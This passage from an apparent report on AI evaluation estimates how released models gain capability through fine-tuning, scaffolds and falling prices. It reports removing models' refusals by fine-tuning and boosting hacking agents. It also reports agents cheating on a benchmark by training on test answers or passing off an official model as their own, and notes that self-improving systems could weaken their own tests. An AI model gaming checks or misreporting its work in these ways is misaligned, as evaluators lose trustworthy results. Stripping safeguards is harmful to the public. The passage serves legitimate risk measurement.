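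That estimate covers one successful training run on existing data. Self-training and reinforcement learning also use compute to generate the data. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and is trained only on the successful ones, it has to generate about ten tokens for each one used in training. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation takes 20 operations per weight for every 6 used in training. The total is more than four times the original estimate, not including the compute used by the verifier.

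Failed runs add to the compute used. In one example from Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100 to train a model with 4 billion weights to write Python functions. It started with about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through, so more than half of the chip time produced nothing. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples and later used 30,000. The final model scored 37.3%, up from 0%.

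Labour and data can cost far more than the chips. A week of an engineer's salary would pay for many 13-hour runs, and experts may need to write or check specialised examples. AI agents reduce the labour cost. In that example, Opus's model calls cost $4.62.

### Plotting performance against compute

Evaluators can fine-tune the model at several compute budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 H100-hours, and plot the score against compute to see whether more training would help. They should choose the training settings on development tasks and keep the scaffold and token budget the same throughout. As with a capability curve, a score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve.

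The curve also shows how cheaply an outsider could reach a given score. Wei suggests that this cost matters legally, because liability for negligence in US law depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a cheap, simple modification is easier to foresee.

In their study of hacking agents, Wei and colleagues separate the compute used to prepare an agent from the compute used to run it. If preparation costs A and each of n tasks costs d to run, the average cost per task is

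A/n + d.

The number of tasks therefore affects which method looks best. In that study, collecting successful attempts and training on them took 5.98 H100-hours. That is about 10 minutes of chip time per task over the study's 36 test tasks, but it would be 6 seconds per task over 3,600 similar tasks. A comparison on a small test set therefore overstates how much compute per task fine-tuning would take for anyone who plans to use the model at scale.

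### Five methods under one budget

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to improve a hacking agent, each with a budget of 8 H100-hours, or about $36 at the cloud prices they used. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten broken tasks, they used 54 for development and 36 for testing.

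The agent was allowed no help from people or stronger models, because that would have made it unclear how much of the risk came from the model itself. The agent could learn only from whether its own attempts had worked.

| Method | What changes | What 8 H100-hours buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Number of attempts | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps | Large gain that slows with more attempts |
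| Longer attempts | Number of steps | Up to 5 attempts of 50 steps | Large gain until the agent gets stuck repeating commands |
| Prompt refinement | Prompt, after each failure | Up to 15 attempts | Largest gain |
| Self-training | Weights | Training, then up to 3 further attempts | Better than the original at every number of attempts after moderate training |
| Workflow refinement | Scaffold | About three redesigns | Some gain, with erratic results along the way |

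The gain of more than 40% from prompt refinement is relative to the 58% baseline, so the success rate rose to at least 81%, at least 23 points higher. Part of the gain comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline counts one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

That gain also came with the weights frozen, so it does not measure fine-tuning. Self-training was the only one of the five methods that changed the weights. The researchers ran the agent once on the 54 development tasks, kept its 33 successful attempts and split them into 181 training examples. Five passes of training on these examples improved the agent's performance on unseen test tasks.

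Training the model for longer, to ten passes through the data, improved its single-attempt results on the development tasks but made its attempts more alike. With many attempts per task, it solved fewer tasks than before on both the development and test sets. Fine-tuning can therefore help an attacker who has only one attempt but hurt one who can keep trying. Evaluators should measure both pass@1 and pass@k before and after training.

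The ranking of methods would probably change in other settings. If the first failure alerts the defenders, repeated sampling and prompt refinement are of little use, and an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. A larger budget would also favour self-training, because it used most of the available compute.

The evidence comes from one model and 36 easy tasks, so one task changes the score by 2.8 percentage points. The confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, so they are too narrow for conclusions about hacking in general. A current model may have little room to improve because it may solve most of these exercises on its first attempt. But the researchers used simple methods, and they note that real attackers could add web browsing or reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that inexpensive changes can improve a model's performance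 a great deal, but the 40% figure should not be applied to other models.

### Can AI agents do the fine-tuning?

If AI agents can fine-tune models well, outsiders will need less expertise to improve a released one. PostTrainBench measures how close agents are to this. An agent receives a base model, which has had only pre-training, and has ten hours on a single H100 to raise its score on one benchmark. The agent can search the web but gets no training data or starter code. PostTrainBench uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and tests them on seven benchmarks, which include mathematics, programming, science and medical conversations. The average score gives more weight to benchmarks where the official versions of the models improve least on the base models.

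| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5% |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuned by Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions, fine-tuned by the developers | 51.1% |

In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores about 28%, up from the earlier version. Epoch AI charts newer results from the public leaderboard.

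The comparison with untrained base models exaggerates how much the agents' training helped. With solved examples added to the prompt, the base models scored 18.1%, only about 5 points below what Opus 4.6 achieved with ten hours of training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Scoring much higher would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

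Agents averaged 10–12% after one hour and improved with more time. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours.

Agents did much better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google trained its version for many uses, so an outsider who cares about only one may not need to match the developer's budget.

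Some agents cheated, which is a risk for anyone measuring fine-tuning gains. An AI judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for using test questions or close copies as training data. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted an official model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the answers to the function-calling test. The benchmark gives flagged runs the base model's score, but the judge may miss some cheating.

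PostTrainBench is weaker evidence about improving a model that its developer has already fine-tuned, because the developer has already made much of the easy gain. The models it tests are also very small.

### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

A low score may not mean that a model lacks ability. In PostTrainBench, the base model Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on a four-option science test, where random guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Fine-tuning can fix the answer format, which reveals knowledge already in the weights, or it can teach the model knowledge or skills it didn't have.

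Evaluators should attribute a gain differently depending on whether fine-tuning drew out what the model already knew or taught it something new. Suppose a released model scores 10% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Training it to stop refusing raises the score to 35%, and further training on the subject raises it to 42%. The first 25 points are an elicitation gap, because the released model already had the knowledge and its original score was too low. The other 7 are a post-release gain if the extra training supplied something the model lacked. Removing refusals can produce a gain only once, but the gain from training on the subject could grow as people collect better data.

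Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. If the weaker model improves, some of the gain comes from the stronger model. The gain may also depend on whether outsiders can keep using the stronger model.

Several tests can help to separate the two:

- **Prompt the original model well.** Anything it can do with solved examples and a good scaffold does not need teaching.
- **Give it many attempts.** If the original model solves a task once in 100 attempts and the fine-tuned one solves it half the time, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. This works only where guessing is unlikely to succeed.
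- **Train it on something unrelated.** If practice with history questions in the same format raises a chemistry score, the model probably already knew the chemistry.
- **Hide a known ability.** Researchers can train a model to fail unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether light fine-tuning restores the ability without it. If it doesn't, the same method may miss abilities that are hidden for other reasons.

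None of these gives a sharp boundary. A model may know every step of a procedure but be unable to carry them out in order, and practice might fix that without adding any facts. In the hacking study, for example, the original model produced all 33 successful attempts used for self-training, yet training on them helped with new tasks.

Contamination is a third possible explanation. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers put five copies of some mathematics and programming test questions into the early part of an extended pre-training run. The boost to scores faded as pre-training continued. Fine-tuning on clean data then revived some of it, with scores up to 4 points above those of models that had never seen the questions. A clean fine-tuning set therefore doesn't guarantee that a gain is real, so evaluators also need test questions written after the model's training.

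### Developers' worst-case tests

A developer that releases a model's weights can't stop outsiders from fine-tuning them, so before release it may fine-tune the model itself to see how dangerous they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

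At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 H100-hours, or 25,000 times the 13-hour run above. At the same chip speed, that is a quarter of the compute used to pre-train the model in that example. A slightly larger budget would pass the European Commission's threshold of one-third.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

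In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. The largest change was on written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of four main tests and trailed it on the other three.

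Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. If they are right, the improvement came mostly from access to information already in the model or on the web, and less from new knowledge added by training.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the original model never refused the exercises. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On more realistic simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. The browser barely helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%.

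The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for this kind of work, so no easy gains remained. Training on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 did not help, and having the model choose among several possible actions at each step helped only a little. More retries would improve its results, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises.

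OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers did not fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The test could also understate the risk, because the training sets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that restoring biology data might not bring a quick gain, but it doesn't settle what training on the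 most hazardous texts would do.

A "worst case" of this kind is therefore an estimate of what one skilled team could do with the methods of August 2025. It is still much stronger evidence than testing only the released version, which would have scored zero on the written biology questions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such tests as necessary before release.

Developers can help later evaluators by publishing separate scores for the released model, the model without refusals and the model with specialist training, along with the compute used at each stage. If an outside team later reports a higher score than the released model's, readers could then see whether the team had found a better method or only removed the refusals.

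## Tracking how fast gains accumulate

A single retest shows how much a released model has gained by one date. To judge how long an earlier finding will hold, evaluators also need to know how fast the model is gaining, which requires testing the same model repeatedly. Most published trends instead track the best model at each date.

Lifland and colleagues separate three reasons why scores rise over the years: new models run with unchanged methods, an old model runs with new methods, or both change. Only tests of the second case measure post-release gain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the first. AISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On one SWE-bench leaderboard, every model likewise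 runs in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, while the full leaderboard mixes new models with new scaffolds.

### A panel of frozen models

The most direct method is to retest a panel, a fixed group of models with frozen weights, at regular intervals. The models should be downloadable, because developers withdraw closed ones. When METR (2026) updated its time-horizon tests, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to how the scaffold calls tools.

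A yearly round of tests could work like this:

1. Prepare new tasks of the same kind as the original ones.
2. Run each model on them in its release setup, meaning the scaffold, tools and token budget that gave its best result at release.
3. Choose the best current setup for each model on separate development tasks, trying the same number of candidates and spending the same amount of work every year.
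4. Run the chosen setup on the new tasks with the original token budget, and compare the two results task by task.

Measuring gains from the model's best result at release excludes the elicitation gap from the rate of improvement. Fine-tuned versions need a separate curve because their weights have changed.

Without the second step, a change in the tasks can be mistaken for progress. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how software developers screened a benchmark for vague instructions and unfair tests. GPT-4o, in its best scaffold, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened set, although neither the model nor the scaffold had improved.

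Even when a model's weights are frozen and can't learn the test tasks, new tasks are necessary because people who write scaffolds study public benchmarks. The tasks also have to be hard enough to leave room for several years of gains. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so no later scaffold could improve its score on them.

The evaluators' own software will change too. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, giving each a version number and noting whether it expects the change to affect scores. A panel needs the same kind of log, plus working copies of the old scaffolds.

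Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Testing eight models on 200 tasks with two setups takes 3,200 runs. At $10 per run, roughly AISI's average for long hacking attempts, a round would cost $32,000, excluding the search for better setups.

### Turning the results into a rate

The gain in any year is the difference between the two setups on that year's tasks. In this hypothetical example, the release setup was the best available at the start:

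| Years since release | Release setup | Best current setup | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22% | 37% | 15 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 18% | 41% | 23 | 1.15 |

The model gained 0.73 in log-odds in the first year and 0.42 in the second. An evaluator who looked only at the best scores would have seen a second-year gain of 4 points, from 37% to 41%. The actual gain was 8 points, but the second year's tasks were harder, which lowered the scores.

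To express the rate as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the evaluator also needs to know how much extra training compute would raise the score. If tenfold compute adds 20 points on these tasks, the first year's gain of 15 points is equivalent to 15/20, or 0.75, orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 5.6. The second year's 8 points are equivalent to 0.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.5. Because CEGs multiply, the yearly rate should be the change in the logarithm of the CEG. Log-odds are safer for a long series because they don't require a new estimate of the benefit of compute for every set of tasks.

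The gain seems to have slowed from 15 points to 8, but the measurements are too imprecise to confirm it. With 200 tasks and paired results, each measured gain has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The slowdown is calculated from two such measurements, one of them counted twice, so its standard error is √5 × 3.3, or about 7.4 points, which is larger than the slowdown itself. Adding tasks would reduce this error most. Averaging over eight models helps less than averaging over eight independent experiments would, because the models share the same tasks and often the same scaffolds.

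### Leaderboards, prizes and automated searches

The easiest substitute for a panel is to take all of one model's entries on a public leaderboard and plot the best score so far against the date. Two biases distort the resulting curve.

The first comes from the number of tries. In the earlier example of ten equally good scaffolds, luck made the best one look about 3.6 points better than it was. With 100 scaffolds, the best would look about 5.9 points better, so the record would rise by 2.3 points as entries accumulate, even though nothing had improved. Retesting each record holder on new tasks removes this false gain. But a hundred teams are also more likely than ten to find a scaffold that really is better. That gain depends on effort as well as time, so a rate per year means little unless the number of tries is reported with it.

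The second bias arises because people lose interest in old models. If developers submit 40 scaffolds for a model in its first year and two in its third, its record will flatten for lack of attempts, even if the newest methods would help it. Lifland and colleagues expect researchers to favour enhancements that help larger models, which also makes it hard to tell whether returns on a single old model are diminishing. The panel deals with this by giving old and new models equal effort, although some recent scaffolds won't fit an old model's context window or tool format.

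Effort also differs between subjects. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the best models' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had tried to raise scores there.

Prizes can direct effort to a neglected model or subject. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, look to open competitions to do this. According to The Decoder, they argue that ordinary tests underestimate AI, because later teams raised scores on two older hacking benchmarks by changing the setup. Google's Project Naptime, for example, reached 100% on one benchmark's memory attacks. AISI's bounty programme offered to license scaffolds that improve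 performance on its tasks. A single competition measures performance at only one point in time. To measure the rate of improvement, the organisers would have to repeat it every year with the same frozen model, similar prize money and hidden tasks, and publish the number of entrants.

Automated search makes effort easier to hold constant. An AI agent can write and test scaffolds for an old model under a set token budget, and evaluators can repeat the search a year later with the same budget. If the agent runs on a newer model the second time, the old model may improve because the agent is better at finding scaffolds. This still counts as post-release gain, since outsiders can use the newer agent too. Repeating the search with both the old and new agents would show how much of the gain comes from the newer agent and how much from other changes.

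### Same-model results so far

A true time series requires testing the same model weights at two or more dates, each time with the best methods then available. The table lists the published results that come closest to this.

| Model and test | Results | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | About 33% in a simple scaffold, 62.2% in the best public one | Different methods, not different dates |
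| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% in an early scaffold, 28.3% in CodeR | Older and newer methods, without test dates |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 48.1% alone, 56.9% with ReAct, 68.1% with Reflexion, 86.9% with LATS | Different methods, with all the scaffold results from October 2023 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 67–87% alone, 94.4% with LATS | A rough time series from March to October 2023 |
| Several models, Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified | Significantly higher after February 2026 | Two dates, but several changes at once |
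| 14 models, METR's time-horizon tasks | Mostly within the earlier margins of error | Two dates, but no search for better methods |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures come from Pimpale and colleagues. Their simple scaffold had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They attribute the 29-point gap to the extra tools, inference compute and benchmark-specific prompts that the best scaffolds typically have. Both setups were available at about the same time, so dividing the gap by the model's age would not give a meaningful rate. Anthropic released an updated model under the same name in October 2024, so a careful comparison would have to specify the exact version.

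In August 2024, OpenAI took two GPT-4 scores from a public leaderboard, one with the worst scaffold and one with the best. The worst was an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and added it to the prompt. GPT-4's odds of success were about 14 times as high with the best, CodeR. Most of that difference probably reflects progress in scaffolds after GPT-4's release, because agents that could explore and edit code were still new. But comparing extremes exaggerates the typical gain, and some of the difference may come from changes to the model, since OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 during that period.

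The estimated rate of improvement on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, depends heavily on the baseline. Lifland and colleagues collected results from published papers, four of which tested GPT-4 without a scaffold and reported scores of 67%, 82%, 87% and 80%. That 20-point range is wider than the 15-point gain from their average, 79%, to the score with LATS. Over seven months, the gain works out at 1.6 log-odds a year from the highest baseline and 3.6 from the lowest. LATS also used about 168 times as much inference compute, by its developers' count, so neither figure is a rate at constant inference compute.

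In February 2026, Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, then re-evaluated key models. We can't tell how much of the resulting improvement came from each change, and some of it may only reflect corrections to faults in the old set-up. METR's update is more useful as a check on how stable the estimates are. They moved little when METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them.

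AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several years, but the models change along the way. At each date, it compares the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest agent built by outsiders. The outsiders' advantage on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when their scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, even the newest model in a simple scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now add less, the benchmark is running out of hard tasks, or scaffold developers haven't caught up with the latest models. OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen its problems in training, so extending the comparison on that benchmark would not show which explanation is right.

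There is very little evidence on how these gains accumulate over time. No published series appears to combine frozen weights, several test dates, equal effort and unseen tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found too little data in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to determine how scaffolds had improved over time or how much more they could improve.

### Falling prices

A frozen model can also become more useful because it gets cheaper to run. Suppose its success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, and the increase is the same for every doubling of the budget. There are log₂(50/2), or about 4.64, doublings between the two budgets, so each one adds

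(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points.

If the price per token halves, a user can buy twice as many tokens with the same money, which raises the score by 5.4 points. Once the capability curve plateaus, cheaper tokens save money but don't raise the score.

Evaluators should plot performance against tokens and, separately, against spending, so they can distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to lower prices. A better scaffold raises both curves, while a price cut raises only the spending curve.

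Published price trends are much too steep for this calculation. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, with rates from 9-fold to 900-fold for other levels of performance. Like Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, these figures follow the cheapest model at each date, which is usually a newer one. In the example, a 40-fold price cut would add about 29 points in a year, but if the price of running the old model fell only 1.5-fold, the gain would be about 3 points.

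*The Price of Progress* (2025) comes closer to separating the causes. It tracks the falling cost of open-weight models, where price cuts are more likely to reflect technical improvements than changes in profit margins, then divides by the improvement in hardware prices to estimate algorithmic progress. But some of that progress consists of better models, which again don't improve a frozen one.

Evaluators can directly measure the cost of using each model in a panel by running the same weights every year with the best serving software, recording the chip time per million tokens, and multiplying it by the current rental price of the chips. They should also check that the cheaper service gives the same answers. With a closed model, the developer sets the price and often leaves it unchanged until it withdraws the model.

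### The SaferAI forecast

Lifland and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to estimate how fast these gains accumulate, as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people improved the software around it. Their central estimate is that post-training enhancements add one order of magnitude of CEG a year, equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

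They started with published techniques, from solved examples in the prompt (May 2020) to the LATS scaffold (October 2023), and adjusted each CEG to an "average task". They then had to guess how well the techniques combine. Within each category, they gave a new technique an exponent between 0 (it adds nothing) and 1 (its gain multiplies in full). Toolformer, for example, has an adjusted CEG of 7 but overlaps with earlier tools, so they gave it an exponent of 0.3, which raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

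To combine the five categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

The constant M is 0 if only the best category counts and 1 if all five multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, which they call arbitrary. By October 2023, their totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The table shows the formula's results for these numbers, along with the yearly growth they report for each constant.

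| Constant M | Combined CEG in October 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | about 46,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40-fold |

The guess about M thus changes the combined gain by a factor of 2,000, and there is little evidence for any particular value. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct alone had a CEG of about 4 and LATS alone about 400. Together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 given by multiplying their separate gains. Lifland and colleagues had expected these two scaffolds to combine badly, and they note that this is a single result.

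Small inconsistencies also affect the results. The total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134 when a technique with an exponent of 0 is added, which should have left it unchanged. Keeping it at 30 would reduce the combined figure from 46,000 to about 19,000. Lifland and colleagues also meant to exclude techniques that multiply inference costs by more than 100, but they included LATS and a verifier that costs 200 times as much as a single answer. They accept that growing inference compute biases their trend upwards, but guess that the enhancements they missed roughly cancel this out.

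A deeper problem is that the CEGs come from different models. The forecast tracks a growing collection of techniques, but it doesn't show that any one model gained from them year after year. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns on a fixed model but could not measure them. They caution against taking the tenfold figure too seriously and recommend testing combinations of enhancements directly on a fixed model.

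Such experiments could test the forecast. According to Epoch AI, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, so a tenfold CEG each year would raise a frozen model's score by about 12 points a year while the score remains in the middle of the scale. The range from 4-fold to 40-fold corresponds to about 7 to 19 points a year. A panel with enough tasks could rule out much of that range within two years. Until someone runs such a panel, the forecast is more useful as a record of how quickly researchers invented enhancements between 2020 and 2023 than as a growth rate for today's models.

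### Does a frozen model have a ceiling?

Growth at a constant rate can't continue forever on a test with a maximum score. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues formalize this intuition, claiming that rewriting the scaffold can extend what a frozen model achieves, but only up to a limit set by its weights.

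The researchers prove that if a system's quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed some maximum B, its total future gains can't exceed B − V₀. For example, a model that scores 40% on a test can gain at most 60 percentage points in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The researchers checked the algebra by computer, and it is correct.

The conclusion about frozen models needs two further assumptions, both stated openly. The first is that a new scaffold can extend the range of results a model can reach without changing its weights. Good evidence supports this, including Gai's proof about repeated calls. The second is that a given set of weights has some maximum quality, whatever scaffold the model builds for itself. This second assumption directly implies that the model can't pass its ceiling without new weights, so the argument gives no independent evidence that such a ceiling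 exists below a perfect score.

Even if the second assumption is true, it covers only scaffolds "the model can construct". People, or a newer model, may build a better one. A scaffold can also include tools that do the difficult part of the task. An old language model connected to a chess program can play at the program's level, and one allowed to call a stronger model can pass the question on to it. The ceiling is meaningful only if the permitted tools and helpers are specified.

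The proof also doesn't establish how quickly the gains must shrink. The model that starts at 40% could gain a percentage point a month for five years and stay within the limit. Whether gains appear to slow also depends on the unit. A rise from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% looks like a sharp slowdown in percentage points, from 9 to 0.9, but the two steps are almost equal in log-odds, at 2.4 and 2.3. On a task where a single failure can do serious harm, the second step may be as valuable as the first.

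Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how gains shrink in practice. They gave Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. With Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 15.6 points in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. With Haiku, it rose by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points. But problems already solved count as zero gain in later rounds, and the unsolved ones tend to be harder, so the gains would shrink even without a ceiling. The scaffold also stayed the same throughout.

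In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, so the pattern may reflect how both people and machines edit code.

The researchers propose a better experiment, which they have not run. It would keep one model fixed and test four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools during a run and keep them. Every round would run on every task, even after a success. If each new capability lets the model solve tasks that it had failed in many earlier attempts, the scaffold has extended what the model can do. If coverage is the same in all four, scaffold changes of this kind add little. A plateau would show the limit of those four scaffolds but would not prove that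 the model had reached its own limit.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A model that improves its own scaffold could shorten the time between new methods. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe self-improvement through scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than self-improvement through new weights, but less stable.

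In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO already modified its own problem-solving rules, but it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove rules that led nowhere. According to Ren and colleagues, today's agents also need reliable feedback. Automatic tests can provide it, but a system that is allowed to rewrite its own tests can make them easier instead of improving.

Several recent systems improve code or scaffolds without changing the model's weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues list STOP, FunSearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This beat two kinds of process that people had designed in advance when the model was strong, but lost to both when the model was medium-strength. That fits the idea that the model limits what self-improvement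 can achieve, though we can't tell from one such comparison where the limit is.

The automated searches in *Self-Harness*, *Task-CoEvolve* and *Harness-Delta Attribution* had very mixed results, and none shows self-improvement speeding up. Showing that would require a series of rounds in which each gain was at least as large as the one before, measured on new tasks with a constant search budget.

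Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort when search is automated. A search that runs for a weekend may find improvements that would have taken outside developers a year, and then find nothing more for months. The measured rate of improvement would therefore depend heavily on the period chosen. Evaluators should report gains per dollar or token of search as well as gains per year.

How fast old models improve also depends on whether scaffolds transfer between models. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a search that evolves scaffolds around a frozen model, so any gain comes from the scaffold. Its developers have not measured how much of an evolved scaffold's benefit remains with a different model, or how much faster a new search runs if it starts from the old results, though they say the experiment would be cheap. If most of the benefit transfers, old models will keep gaining from work done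 on new ones. If little does, each old model will need its own search, and those that nobody works on will stop improving.

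## Using the measurements as warning indicators

An inability argument depends on assumptions about what people will do with a model after its release tests. A developer that reports that its model cannot carry out an attack also assumes, for example, that nobody will write a much better scaffold for it next month. Evaluators can quantify each assumption, measure it regularly and decide in advance what reading would prompt a new assessment. If they wait for the reading before deciding, a developer with a product to sell will be tempted to explain the result away.

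### From assumptions to indicators

The table covers four common assumptions. The intervals are only starting points, because there is so little evidence on how fast gains accumulate.

| Assumption | Indicator | Data source | How often | Reading that prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold adds more than M points | Gain over the release baseline at the same token budget | Repeated tests of the frozen model on new tasks, with leaderboards as a rough guide in between | Every three months | Upper end of the interval, plus the gain expected before anyone can respond, reaches M |
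| Success costs more than an attacker would pay | Lowest cost per success in any known setup | Logs of test runs, recalculated at current prices | Every three months, and after a large price cut | Lower end of the interval falls below the attacker's assumed budget |
| Fine-tuning within budget B does not reach the threshold | Best score from any fine-tuning that costs up to B | The developer's own fine-tuning tests and modified versions that outsiders publish | Every six months, and after a notable new method or dataset | Upper end of the interval reaches the threshold |
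| A longer run does not reach the threshold | Score and slope of the capability curve at the largest budget tested | Long test runs | When the developer raises a limit or prices fall sharply | Extending the curve to ten times the tokens reaches the threshold |

The release test determines M. If a model scored 35% and the level of concern is 50%, M is at most 15 points, and less if the evaluators think they missed some of the model's ability. A sudden rise on a related benchmark is a good reason to run the real test early, but it can't replace it, because leaderboards mostly cover harmless tasks and attackers don't publish their scaffolds.

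The cost assumption is surprisingly hard to support with direct evidence. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. At d dollars per attempt, the evaluators can then claim only that a success costs more than

d ÷ (3/n) = nd/3,

which is a third of what they spent. After 300 failures at $50 each, they have spent $15,000 and have ruled out only costs below about $5,000. Ruling out a cost of $1 million in this way would take $3 million of failed runs. Evaluators therefore have to infer high costs indirectly, for example from how quickly success rates fall as tasks get harder, and that inference needs checking too.

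Two changes that are each harmless alone can also invalidate the cost assumption when combined. Suppose a success costs $20,000 at release and the developer believes attackers would pay no more than $8,000. A scaffold that doubles the success rate at the same cost per attempt would lower the cost to $10,000, and so would halving token prices. Both together would lower it to $5,000, which is below the $8,000 limit.

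For fine-tuning, the developer should state B in dollars. The same sum buys more training as chips and methods improve, so a year-old test that spent $1 million used less training than an attacker could buy for $1 million today.

### A worked example

Suppose a model was 15 points below the threshold at release. Six months later, evaluators find a scaffold that raises its score by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10. The model is now 9 points below the threshold on the central estimate and 5 points below on the upper bound.

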